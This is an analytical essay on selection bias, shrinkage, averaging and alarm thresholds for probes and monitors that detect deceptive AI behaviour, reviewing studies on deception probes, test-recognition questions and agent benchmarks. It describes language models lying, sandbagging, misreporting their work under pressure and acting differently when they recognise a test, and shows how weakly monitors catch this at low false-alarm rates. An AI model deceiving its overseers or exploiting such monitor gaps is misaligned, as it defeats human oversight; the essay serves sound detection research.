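Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, used a method for training deception probes that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research had developed. The researchers give the model a statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", twice as the model's own answer, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. They record the model's activations at one layer while it processes the answer, leaving out the last five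 tokens (words or pieces of words) so that the probe can't rely on whether the statement turns out true or false. They then fit the probe, a logistic regression (a standard linear classifier), to tell the two sets of activations apart. In a new conversation, the probe should give a high score when the model intends to deceive.

Each step involves a choice. Natarajan and colleagues had 57 pairs of honest and deceptive instructions, 12 sets of training statements, five rules for which tokens to average over, and three layers, giving 10,260 possible combinations. They trained 2,000 probes from these combinations on Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google, and also tuned the regularisation, a penalty that keeps the probe's weights small.

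Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tried ten settings for each of five ways to fit a probe, which makes 50 candidates from one layer and one set of training examples. Probes that contain a small neural network also depend on a random seed, which sets their starting weights. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained each design with 100 seeds.

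Researchers can even choose which direction of a score indicates deception. One of Goldowsky-Dill's probes contrasts the answers "Yes" and "No" to the question "Are you being deceptive?" According to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), the probe's creators reversed the intuitive direction because the reverse worked better in their results. In that paper's tests, the ranking of this probe and two others from the same earlier study changed from one test set to another.

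Natarajan and colleagues scored all 2,000 probes on the same labelled examples, so the probes are not 2,000 independent tries. They also calculated how much of the variance in AUROC each choice explained.

| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens averaged | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Probes that share an instruction pair therefore score similarly, so the search is closer to choosing among a few dozen pairs than among thousands of probes. But the 70.6 percent reflects chance as well as differences in quality. If a pair happens to suit these particular examples, all the probes trained with it score higher, and the analysis attributes that gain to the pair.

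### Choosing one probe for every kind of deception

Natarajan and colleagues then kept the layer, statements and token rule fixed, and varied only the instructions. They used 150 held-back examples to choose the best single probe, 25 honest and 25 deceptive from each of three data sets. They then evaluated that probe on ten data sets, which included the remaining examples from those three. The baseline probe, trained with Goldowsky-Dill's default instructions, averaged an AUROC of 0.689 on the ten sets. The chosen probe averaged 0.721, a gain of 0.032.

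Choosing the probe did not inflate this figure, because the 150 examples used to choose it were not used in the evaluation. But those examples may not have been enough to identify the best probe. None came from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, which supplied five of the ten evaluation sets. A third of them came from Convincing Game, where the baseline already had an AUROC of 0.984, leaving little room for good probes to differ. A single probe chosen on a more varied set might therefore achieve more than this gain of 0.032.

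AI Liar, the smaller of Bajwa and Poesio's deception test sets, has 54 examples. If Natarajan and colleagues took their 50 held-back examples from those, only two honest and two deceptive ones remained for testing. The AUROC on this set would then be an average over four pairs, yet it counts for a tenth of the overall average.

### Choosing the best probe for each data set

The second approach matched probes to kinds of deception. Sixteen of the instruction pairs each target one type from a published taxonomy, such as white lies, evasion, concealment or forgery. For each of the ten data sets, Natarajan and colleagues scored the taxonomy probes on that set and reported the highest AUROC. These highest scores averaged 0.797, which is 0.108 above the baseline. They call this a post-hoc oracle analysis and treat the result as an upper bound on what matched probes could achieve.

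The gain of 0.108 comes from selection bias and, if a probe trained on concealment detects concealment better, from specialisation. The selection bias arises because the same examples are used both to pick the best probe and to score it.

We can estimate how large the second part could be. The ten data sets have a median size of about 200 examples. With 100 honest and 100 deceptive examples and a true AUROC of 0.70, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of 0.037. The expected maximum of 16 independent standard normal variables is 1.77. If all 16 probes were exactly as good as the baseline and made independent errors, the best would appear to beat it by 0.065 AUROC on average. The apparent gain would fall to 0.046 if the errors had a correlation of 0.5, and to 0.029 if they had a correlation of 0.8.

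The probes are correlated. When Natarajan and colleagues grouped them by the similarity of their scores, six probes had correlations of 0.84 to 0.97 with each other, another six had 0.52 to 0.90, and three had 0.58 to 0.74. The sixteenth, for counterfeit evidence, formed its own group. The probes' scores are correlated partly because they all respond to real deception, so the correlations only roughly indicate how much their errors overlap. The calculation also assumes that the probes are equally good, which is the case in which luck contributes most. Selection bias could plausibly explain a few hundredths of the gain, but not all of it.

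The gains are very uneven. Natarajan and colleagues give figures for these five data sets.

| Data set | Baseline AUROC | Best taxonomy probe | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 | 0.323 |
| MASK, doubling down | 0.565 | 0.727 | 0.162 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 | 0.139 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 | 0.059 |
| Convincing Game | 0.984 | 0.985 | 0.001 |

In the known-facts set, a model that knows the right answer has an incentive to deny it. The best taxonomy probe's gain of 0.323 over the baseline on this set is far too large to be luck, and without this set the average gain falls to 0.084. But the baseline probe's AUROC of 0.374 is worse than guessing, because it tends to score honest answers above deceptive ones. Reversing its scores would give 0.626 and reduce the gain to 0.071. Knowing to reverse them would require labelled examples of this kind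 of lie, and allowing reversal doubles the number of candidates.

One example from Natarajan and colleagues suggests why specialised probes can help. A model plays a Boeing spokesperson, and an airline executive asks it about software faults in the 737 MAX. The baseline probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, while the probe trained on overt lies classified it as honest. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the baseline may respond to a model departing from its role, whereas the overt-lie probe responds more to whether the statement is correct. The example illustrates this explanation but doesn't establish it, because it is a single case chosen after the fact.

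The probes behind the 0.032 and 0.108 figures may also come from different pools of candidates. Natarajan and colleagues describe the single probe as chosen without the taxonomy, which suggests that it came from the 34 more general instruction pairs. If so, part of the difference could reflect better instructions in the taxonomy pool.

### Split halves and synthetic tests

Natarajan and colleagues ran two checks on whether the matched probes had done well by chance. In the first, they divided each data set in half at random, chose the best of the 16 taxonomy probes on one half, and ranked all 16 on the other. They did this ten times for each data set. The chosen probe ranked first on the other half in 45 percent of splits and in the top three in 67 percent. If the probes were equally good, we would expect 6.25 and 18.75 percent. The average rank correlation between the two halves was 0.69.

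This rules out pure luck as the explanation for the winners. It doesn't by itself show specialisation, because a probe that was best at detecting every kind of deception would also win consistently. Natarajan and colleagues report ranks on the unused half but not the most useful number, which is how far the chosen probe's AUROC exceeds the baseline's on that half. They could have calculated this from the same splits.

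The rank correlation allows a rough estimate. Suppose each half gives a probe's true AUROC plus independent noise, and c is the correlation between halves. The share of a probe's lead that is real on one half is then c, by the formula for regression to the mean. The full data set has half the noise variance, so the share rises to

2c/(1 + c)

With c = 0.69, this is 82 percent. If the average taxonomy probe were as good as the baseline, the gain of 0.108 would shrink to about 0.09. This estimate treats a rank correlation as an ordinary correlation and applies an average to ten very different data sets. It therefore indicates only that most of the gain probably survives.

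The results for individual data sets vary considerably around the average. On Instructed Deception, where the model is told to deceive, the same probe won all ten times and also came first on every second half. On known facts, the same probe won nine times out of ten, with a rank correlation of 0.74. On doubling down, where the model must maintain an earlier lie, the rank correlation was only 0.20. By the formula, only a third of the winner's lead over the other probes on this data set reflects real quality. The gain here was the second largest, at 0.162, but on the same assumptions it would shrink to about 0.05. If most taxonomy probes beat the baseline on this set, more of the gain would be real, but it would have little to do with choosing the right probe.

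The second check used synthetic data. For each of the 16 types of deception, Natarajan and colleagues prompted the model to commit it or avoid it, with wording that differed from the training instructions. They then tested the probe named after that type. Its AUROC has no selection bias because the probe wasn't chosen by its score. The matching probe ranked in the top three for 8 of the 16 types, compared with about 3 expected by chance, and beat the baseline for 12.

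The matched probes for evasion, hoaxes and forgery had AUROCs of 0.989 or more, but Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that many other probes also did well on the same data. They conclude that the probes partly share a general signal of deceptive intent. The synthetic tests therefore support some specialisation, but they don't show that the gain of 0.108 is achievable on the ten original data sets, which involve less explicit forms of lying. A direct test would match a probe to each original set by its description alone, before anyone scored the probe on that set.

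With enough labelled examples of the deception that matters, training a new probe may work better than choosing an existing one. Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on 80 percent of each of ten data sets and tested them on the rest, and the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. However, such a probe can learn quirks of its data set that have nothing to do with deception, and testing it on held-out examples from the same data set would not reveal this.

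### Choosing on the training data

Bajwa and Poesio chose the layer for their probes using only the training data. This data came from 306 true statements, each paired with an honest and a deceptive instruction. They had 80 percent of the resulting examples, about 490, available for choosing the layer. They ran five-fold cross-validation for each of the 32 layers, keeping both versions of each statement in the same fold, and took the earliest layer with the highest AUROC.

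For deception, the AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, and layers 12 and 13 both reached 1.000. The tie-breaking rule that selected layer 12 is sensible, but all ten layers performed almost equally well on the training data. An easy training task may not reveal differences between layers that matter on new kinds of deception.

The same difficulty arises in choosing a probe type. Three of the five types that Bajwa and Poesio trained at layer 12 were perfect on held-out training data, but on the role-playing examples the best of the five, which combined logistic regression with averaging over all tokens, had an AUROC of only 0.706. On AI Liar, the best probe was one that uses the difference between the average honest and the average deceptive activations. Choosing on the training data may therefore fail to reduce selection loss, or even increase it, if a different candidate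 is best on the new data.

Bajwa and Poesio also ran the layer search with only the difference-of-averages type, which is quick to compute, then used the chosen layer for all five types. They note that this mildly favours the difference-of-averages type. By their account, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used trained logistic regression probes to choose layer 22 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.964 on the role-playing data. Bajwa and Poesio think the larger model is the most likely reason for the gap between 0.964 and 0.706, so we can learn little from the comparison about which way of choosing a layer is better.

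### Letting validation data choose the method

Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether sparse autoencoders improve probes. A sparse autoencoder represents a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Supporters hope these features make concepts easier to detect when labelled data are scarce.

Kantamneni and colleagues warn that training many probes on such features and asking whether the best one beats ordinary probes on the test set could create the appearance of an advantage, because test results would determine which probe is chosen. They instead imagined someone picking one of several methods by its validation AUROC. They recorded the chosen method's test AUROC, first with only the ordinary methods available and then with the new probes added. They repeated this on 113 data sets, each with up to 1,024 training examples and at least 100 test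 examples.

Adding the new probes slightly lowered the average test AUROC, although they were selected on 14 of the data sets. Weaker candidates can be chosen over better ones by luck, as in the earlier example of one good detector among 19 worse ones. Adding the probes also did not improve the average when Kantamneni and colleagues made training data scarce or the classes unequal in size.

They did use the test data to narrow down their autoencoder settings, choosing by average test AUROC over all the data sets. Luck has little effect on an average over more than a hundred data sets, and any bias would have favoured the autoencoder probes, which still lost the comparison.

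The researchers did not use validation scores to choose among probes when the validation data did not represent the test data. For tests with corrupted labels or shifted inputs, such as text in another language, they compared one ordinary probe with one autoencoder probe, both fixed in advance. This gave up a chance to pick better probes, but the validation scores would have been a poor guide for picking them.

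### A large selection set of the wrong kind

Kramár and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They had far more labelled data than the deception studies. For each probe design, they chose among 100 seeds using a validation set with 8,283 ordinary prompts and 483 attacks. They compared the seeds by a weighted average of error rates, in which a false alarm on an ordinary prompt counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

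Three seeds of each design were compared by their error on the test data: the seed with the median validation error, the seed with the lowest validation error, and the seed with the lowest test error. Compared with using the median seed, choosing by validation error reduced test error by 0.008 on average over ten designs, and by 0.003 for the median design. Choosing by test error reduced it by 0.021. In one design, the seed with the lowest validation error did slightly worse on the test data than the median seed.

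The two averages are in about the same ratio as Natarajan and colleagues' gains of 0.032 and 0.108. In both studies, choosing without the test data achieved about a third of the gain that choosing on the test data seemed to offer. Here the candidates differ only in their random starting weights, so the rest of the apparent gain can't be attributed to specialisation by design.

Sampling noise in the validation set is probably not the main reason for the shortfall. A miss rate of 9 percent on 483 attacks has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, and a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent on 8,283 prompts has one of 0.08 points. With the weights that Kramár and colleagues used, the noise in the validation error is only about 0.001. But their test data include much longer prompts, multi-turn conversations, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), none of which appear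 in the validation data. They made the two sets different on purpose, to test how well the probes cope with new conditions. More validation examples of the same kind would not bring the chosen seed closer to the best one, but they suggest that a better mix of data might.

The choice of design mattered much more than the seed. The median seed of the best design had a test error of 0.025, compared with 0.064 for a simple linear probe. But Kramár and colleagues chose among designs by looking at test results, so the winner's test error is not independent of the choice. They limited this bias by not insisting on the lowest test error. They selected a probe with a test error of 2.64 percent over two others with 2.50 and 2.53 percent, and rejected the 2.50 percent probe because its results were much more uncertain.

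They also resampled the seeds many times to see how often one design's best seed would beat another's. The selected design beat simple linear probes every time. It beat the two designs with lower errors 51 and 48 percent of the time, so the three are effectively tied. These frequencies overstate the certainty that one design is better, because the resampling allows for luck in the seeds but not in the test examples.

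In a much larger search in the same study, Kramár and colleagues generated about 2,500 probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score well. Validation error fell steeply early in the search, but they attribute much of that drop to "climbing randomness", because some random seeds happened to suit the measure better. On the test data, the resulting designs improved on the starting design by less than the validation scores had suggested, though the final design still reduced test error from 3.53 percent to 2.53 percent. To reduce the noise, they scored each new design on several seeds instead of one. They also advise tracking measures that the search does not optimise, which can reveal when it has started to exploit chance or a flaw in the scoring.

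### Choosing sets of questions

A detector can also be a question put to a language model. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell a safety test from ordinary use, because a model that recognises a test might behave better during it. They showed a model a transcript and asked up to five questions about the transcript's origin. The score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

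They had 20 questions and tried every set of one to five, which gives 21,699 candidates. For each model, they chose the set with the highest AUROC on a calibration slice of about 130 transcripts, roughly 20 percent of the data. Many of these sets share most of their questions, so their errors are highly correlated, and choosing the best set inflates its AUROC much less than it would if the 21,699 candidates were independent.

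Li and colleagues validated the method on a smaller collection of 250 transcripts and four models. The chosen questions had AUROCs on held-out transcripts of 0.91 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.90 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.82 for GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.4, they did about as well as five questions that earlier researchers had chosen for a different model. The chosen sets also beat the average of 500 random sets of the same size, so selection helped. Li and colleagues plot the calibration and held-out scores side by side but give no figure for the drop between them. Their main comparison of models uses AUROC on the full collection, which includes the slice used to choose the questions, so the results are still biased upward, though less than they would be on that slice alone.

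Li and colleagues found that no question was in the chosen set for all six models they examined most closely, and they take this as further evidence that each model needs its own questions. This evidence is weak, because thousands of sets were nearly tied and small chance differences in the calibration slice can determine which one is chosen. Two identical models with different slices could easily end up with different sets. The comparison with the fixed questions is more informative. On the full collection, three of the six models gained nothing from their own questions, and the largest gain was 0.08. It would help to know how one new set, chosen on all the models' calibration data together, would have done.

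The table compares how these studies made their choices.

| Study and choice | Examples used to choose | Reported score comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Natarajan and colleagues, one probe | 150 held-back examples | Other examples, ten data sets |
| Natarajan and colleagues, probe for each set | The whole evaluation set | The same examples |
| Bajwa and Poesio, layer | About 490 training examples | Separate data sets |
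| Kantamneni and colleagues, method | Validation data | At least 100 test examples |
| Kramár and colleagues, seed | 8,766 validation examples | Test data of different kinds |
| Kramár and colleagues, design | The test data | The same test data |
| Li and colleagues, questions | About 130 transcripts | Full collection, including those 130 |

### Shrinkage within groups of probes

Shrinkage can correct a winning probe's reported score when a fresh test set is not available. Suppose 16 probes have an average AUROC of 0.70 on 200 examples, with a standard deviation of 0.05 across probes, and the winner scored 0.79. If each score has a standard error of 0.037 and the errors are independent, noise accounts for more than half the variance between probes, and shrinkage lowers the winner's estimate to 0.74. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, noise accounts for less of the variance, and the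 estimate falls only to 0.77. Shrinkage doesn't change the probes' ranking in either case, because they share a test set and a prior.

The order can change if different probes have different priors, and the large effect of the instruction pair is a reason to give them different priors. Suppose the probes trained with one pair average 0.80 and those trained with another average 0.70. The best probe in the first group scored 0.82, and one in the second scored 0.84. If half of each probe's distance from its group average is noise, their estimates become 0.81 and 0.77. The probe with the lower score is now the better choice because its group has a higher average.

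This approach uses scores the search has already produced, and it protects against choosing a single probe that scored best only because of an odd combination of layer and token rule. It can't remove luck on these examples that all probes with the same instructions share. With only a few probes in each group, the group averages are also uncertain.

### Averaging near-tied detectors

When several detectors score nearly the same on the test set, we can average their outputs instead of picking one. To put the outputs on the same scale first, we subtract each detector's average output on a common set of examples, which don't need labels, and divide by its standard deviation on that set.

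Suppose K detectors have the same true AUROC, A, and their scores follow normal distributions with equal spread for safe and unsafe examples. Let r be the correlation between two detectors' scores within each class. Averaging leaves the distance between the two classes unchanged but multiplies the variance within each class by (1 + (K − 1)r)/K. The AUROC of the average is therefore

Φ( Φ⁻¹(A) / √((1 + (K − 1)r)/K) )

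where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The table gives the result for detectors with an AUROC of 0.80.

| Detectors averaged | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.834 | 0.812 | 0.803 |
| 5 | 0.861 | 0.821 | 0.805 |
| 10 | 0.872 | 0.824 | 0.805 |

Picking one of several equally good detectors cannot do better than 0.80 here, however large the selection set is. Averaging helps most when the detectors make different mistakes. It might gain almost nothing with ten probes that differ only in their layer, but a good deal with a probe and a detector that reads the model's text.

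Published studies already use averaging on a small scale. Bajwa and Poesio followed earlier work in averaging three seeds of the one probe type that depended on a seed, instead of choosing the best of the three. Li and colleagues' score is an average of answers. The held-out AUROC of their chosen sets levelled off at about five to seven questions, as we would expect from correlated detectors. Chosen questions had the largest advantage over random ones when there were few of them, so the choice mattered less as more questions were averaged.

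Kramár and colleagues combined two very different detectors, using a probe to decide the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash to decide the uncertain ones, about 8 percent. The combination had a lower error than either the probe or Gemini alone, but the error bars were wide and they chose the best operating point using the test data. They argue that tuning a single parameter this way does little harm.

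Averaging can be worse than using the best detector alone if the detectors are not close in quality. If one has an AUROC of 0.85, another has 0.60, and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, their average has an AUROC of 0.77. Averaging a forgery probe with a probe that detects concealment but not forgery would also dilute the forgery probe's signal on forged evidence. Taking the highest score avoids this dilution, but a false alarm from any one probe is then a false alarm for the whole system. Natarajan and colleagues suggest combining several specialised probes but did not test any combination.

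An average of several detectors also needs to be tested on a new set of labelled examples if the detectors were chosen by their scores. With 20 equally good detectors and independent errors, the top score is too high by 1.87 standard errors on average, and the mean of the top five scores is too high by 1.21. If we decide in advance to average all the candidates of a certain kind, the scores don't affect which detectors are included, so the same labelled examples can give an unbiased score for the average.

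## Setting alarm thresholds with few safe and unsafe examples

In most applications of a detector, false alarms must be rare, so its threshold depends on the few safe examples with the highest scores.

### Why false alarms must be rare

Suppose a detector checks 100,000 conversations a day, of which 10 are unsafe. With a false-positive rate of 1 percent, it raises about 1,000 false alarms a day. Even if it catches all 10 unsafe conversations, only 1 percent of its alarms are real. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the share rises to 9 percent.

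Missed unsafe cases reduce the share of alarms that are real much less than false alarms do. *The First Positive* (2022) gives the example of a medical condition that affects 1 person in 250,000. If a test catches every case and never raises a false alarm, every positive result is real. With one false alarm per 13,000 healthy people, 4.9 percent of positive results are real. If the test also misses 10 percent of cases, that share falls to 4.5 percent.

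Small test sets can hardly measure low false-positive rates. On 50 safe examples, a detector with a 1 percent false-positive rate has a 61 percent chance of raising no false alarms, and one with a 0.1 percent rate has a 95 percent chance.

### No false alarms in 100 examples

If a detector's true false-positive rate is p, the chance that it raises no false alarms on n independent safe examples is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent. Taking logarithms gives

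n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n, known as the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) credited the rule to Hanley, gave it for n above 30, and recommended it to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications. The exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives for small medical trials.

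A detector that raises no false alarms on 100 safe examples could therefore still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 percent. In the earlier example, that would mean 3,000 false alarms a day.

A record with no false alarms is weaker evidence when we choose the detector from several candidates. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 3 percent has a 4.8 percent chance of raising no false alarms on 100 safe examples. If we test 20 such detectors and their false alarms are independent, the chance that at least one has a clean record is 1 − 0.952²⁰, or about 62 percent. A Bonferroni adjustment for the 20 detectors replaces 0.05 with 0.05/20 in the exact formula, which raises the upper limit on the false-alarm rate to 5.8 percent for a clean record on 100 examples.

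| Safe examples, no false alarms | Limit for one detector | Limit for the best of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 21.3% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 11.3% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% |

The adjusted limit is roughly (3 + ln K)/n for K candidates. Keeping the same limit takes twice as many safe examples with 20 candidates as with one, but only 50% more with 400 candidates than with 20.

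### Fitting the threshold is also a selection

These limits assume that we fixed each threshold before seeing the safe examples. In practice we often fit the threshold to those examples, which means choosing among many possible thresholds on the same data.

Suppose we have 100 safe examples and set the alarm threshold at their highest score, so that only higher scores raise an alarm. The measured false-positive rate on these examples is therefore zero. A new safe example raises a false alarm if it outscores all 100. Since all 101 examples come from the same source, each is equally likely to have the highest score, so the true rate averages 1/101, or about 1 percent.

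The false alarm rate also depends on which safe examples are drawn. When the threshold is the highest score among 100 safe examples, the true rate exceeds 3 percent only if all 100 score below the level that 3 percent of safe examples exceed. The probability of this is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The rule of three gives the same limit of about 3 percent.

Thresholds that allow some false alarms have the same problem. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 data sets, each with 1,000 examples, about half of which should not trigger an alarm. For each data set, they used the lowest threshold whose measured false-positive rate was at most 5 percent. The true rate was above 5 percent about half the time, and five-fold cross-validation did no better.

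Their remedy is to set the threshold higher. If it equals the rth highest of m safe scores, the chance that the true rate exceeds a limit α is the chance that fewer than r of the m examples fall in the top α of the distribution:

P(true rate > α) = Σ C(m, j) αʲ(1 − α)ᵐ⁻ʲ, for j from 0 to r − 1

With 100 safe examples and a 5 percent limit on false alarms, the obvious threshold is one that five of the examples score above. The true false alarm rate then exceeds the limit 62 percent of the time. Raising the threshold so that only one example scores above it reduces this to 3.7 percent, but the detector also catches fewer unsafe examples.

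With too few safe examples, even a threshold set at the highest safe score may be too low to keep the false alarm rate within its limit. If the limit is α and there are m safe examples, keeping the chance of exceeding it to at most 5 percent requires (1 − α)ᵐ ≤ 0.05. That takes at least 59 safe examples for a limit of 5 percent and 299 for 1 percent.

Choosing among detectors after fitting their thresholds adds a further bias. Suppose we set the threshold of each of 20 equally good detectors at its highest score on 100 safe examples, then choose the detector that catches the most unsafe examples. This favours detectors whose highest safe score happened to be low, because a lower threshold catches more unsafe examples but also raises more false alarms. If there are many unsafe examples and the detectors' scores are independent, the chosen detector's true false-positive rate averages about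 3.5 percent instead of 1 percent. Refitting its threshold on fresh safe examples removes this bias.

### High AUROC, low detection

A detector can have a high AUROC and still catch few unsafe examples at a low false-positive rate. The AUROC is the average height of the ROC curve over all false-positive rates, so the part below 1 percent contributes at most 0.01. A detector that catches no unsafe examples at false-positive rates up to 1 percent could still have an AUROC of 0.99.

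Tong and colleagues give an example in which the better of two detectors depends on the false-positive rate. For both detectors, safe scores have mean 0 and variance 1, and unsafe scores have mean 1. The variance of the unsafe scores is 1 for the first detector and 6 for the second. The first has the higher AUROC (0.76 versus 0.65). But at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, it catches only 9 percent of unsafe examples, while the second catches 29 percent because more of its unsafe scores are extremely high.

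The same thing happens with real probes. Bajwa and Poesio also trained probes to recognise conversations with serious real-world consequences and tested them on 2,984 conversations.

| Probe | AUROC | Detection at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, all tokens | 0.774 | 5.1% |
| Logistic regression, learned token weights | 0.755 | 7.3% |
| Difference of averages, all tokens | 0.737 | 2.3% |
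| Difference of averages, last token | 0.687 | 2.5% |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.686 | 5.5% |

The probe with the lowest AUROC had the second-highest detection rate at the 1 percent threshold. Detectors should therefore be compared on the measure that matters in use, although that measure is noisier. If half the conversations are safe, only about 15 safe conversations lie above the 1 percent threshold, so small differences in the last column may be due to chance.

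*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on AI agents doing tasks in simulated email, shopping and other applications. Some tasks put the agent under pressure, for instance by giving it a broken file, and it may then misreport what it did. The probe for explicit false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 deceptive and 295 neutral runs. The table gives false-positive rates per neutral turn (one step of a run) and detection rates per deceptive run. The Wilson intervals treat the threshold as fixed.

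| False-positive rate per turn | Deceptive runs caught | Detection | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 | 18.9% | 9% to 34% |
| 2% | 21 of 37 | 56.8% | 41% to 71% |
| 5% | 37 of 37 | 100% | 91% to 100% |

Fourteen of the 37 deceptive runs scored between the 1 and 2 percent thresholds. A small error in setting the threshold could therefore greatly change the detection rate.

Zhang and colleagues also combined this probe with two others, for concealment and evasive wording, and raised an alarm if any of the three crossed its threshold. The combination caught only 35.9 percent of 39 deceptive runs at the 2 percent setting. Nearly all of those runs involved false claims, so the two extra probes had little else to detect, and their false alarms probably made higher thresholds necessary.

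### Alarms per turn and per task

A false-positive rate also has to be stated per unit, such as per step or per task. If a detector has a 5 percent false-positive rate on each of ten independent steps, it raises at least one false alarm on about 40 percent of safe tasks. Gao (2026) argues in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that the threshold should control the rate for the unit on which someone has to act, such as a whole task.

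In AgentDecept, where runs average 16 turns, a false alarm rate of 1 percent per turn would become about 15 percent per run if turns were independent. The AUROC suggests that the true rate per run is much lower. Thirty of the 37 deceptive runs scored below the 1 percent threshold. If 15 percent of neutral runs had scored above it, those neutral runs would have outscored all 30, and the AUROC could not exceed 0.88. The actual AUROC of 0.979 limits the rate per run to about 2.6 percent, provided it compares whole runs by their highest score.

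Gao set a separate threshold for each task on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether planted instructions can hijack an agent. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922 for single attempts, but at a threshold set for 5 percent false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. By the exact version of the rule of three, its true detection rate is probably below 7.6 percent. On two other benchmarks, monitors that combined activations with visible text caught 64 and 72 percent at the 5 percent false-alarm setting, so strict thresholds do not always make probes useless.

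On a fourth benchmark, Gao had only 23 independent safe units for setting the threshold. Limiting the false alarm rate to 10 percent with 95 percent confidence requires 29, so Gao set no threshold and did not count the absence of false alarms as a success.

How many unsafe cases a detector catches also depends on whether its false-alarm rate is set per call or per episode. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) studies agents that other agents recruit to leak information. With a threshold that flagged about 5 percent of model calls in harmless episodes, its main probe caught most leaking calls in the development data. When the threshold instead flagged about 5 percent of whole harmless episodes, the probe caught only about a third of leaking episodes before the first leak.

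The unit can be unclear even in published work. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce Goldowsky-Dill's deception probe. The released code set the probe's 1 percent threshold on single tokens pooled from all the examples, but the published description suggested a threshold on each example's average score. Averages vary less than single tokens, so the token threshold probably flags fewer than 1 percent of those examples when applied to their averages.

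### Examples that share a scenario

The formulas for n safe examples assume that the examples are independent. If 100 safe examples come from ten templates, and a detector flags either every example from a template or none, we have only ten independent observations. Observing no false alarms is then compatible with a true false alarm rate of up to 26 percent.

The effective sample size expresses this loss. Suppose n examples come in groups of g, and the results for two examples in the same group have correlation ρ. Adding the variances and covariances within each group multiplies the variance of the overall average by 1 + (g − 1)ρ. The data are therefore worth as much as

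n/(1 + (g − 1)ρ)

independent examples.

AI Liar's 54 examples come in pairs, an honest and a deceptive version of each scenario, so g is 2. When measuring accuracy, a correlation of 0.5 within pairs gives an effective sample size of 36, and a correlation of 1 gives 27. Pairing can also raise the effective sample size above 54. If a scenario raises the suspicion score of both versions, a detector tends to be right about the deceptive version and wrong about the honest one. This makes the correlation negative, and at −0.3 the effective sample size is 77.

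We don't need to know the correlation if we bootstrap whole scenarios instead of single examples, drawing 27 scenarios each time and including both versions of each. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, also resamples whole questions. With only 27 scenarios, the interval is still approximate. If we split the data into a selection set and a test set, both versions of a scenario should go into the same set. Otherwise, we could choose a detector because it does well on scenarios that reappear in the test set.

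The false-positive rate on AI Liar depends on only its 27 honest examples, each from a different scenario. Even a detector with no false alarms on them could have a true false-positive rate of up to 10.5 percent. Bajwa and Poesio therefore gave no detection rate at a 1 percent false-positive rate for any test set with fewer than 100 safe examples.

Larger benchmarks have clusters too. The 477 pressured tasks in AgentDecept are variants of 257 original tasks. Because these groups differ in size, g becomes the average group size weighted by the number of variants, which is 2.12. With a correlation of 0.5, the 477 variants give about as much information as 305 independent tasks.

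### Labels made by another model

AgentDecept's labels come from a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. It judged each run three times, and at least two judgments had to agree. The judge had to support its findings with exact quotations from the record, which should prevent some errors. Zhang and colleagues flagged doubtful cases for human review, but a flag doesn't show that anyone reviewed the case. The runs used to test the probes also came from Gemini models, so the judge might miss kinds of deception that its own model family tends to produce.

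At a low false-positive rate, a few wrong labels can determine which detector we choose. Suppose a judge labels 300 runs safe, but six of them are deceptive in a way it does not recognise. One detector scores every deceptive run above every honest one. A false-positive rate of 1 percent allows it only three alarms among the 300, so its threshold must exclude half of the six mislabelled runs. If their scores are typical of deceptive runs, it then catches only about half of all deception. Another detector misses the same kind of deception as the judge and gives the six runs low scores, so it appears to catch everything and we would choose it.

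The errors in this example barely affect the AUROC, which is 0.99 for the first detector and 1 for the second. In the AgentDecept test, a few missed deceptions among the 295 neutral runs could likewise explain part of the low detection at 1 percent.

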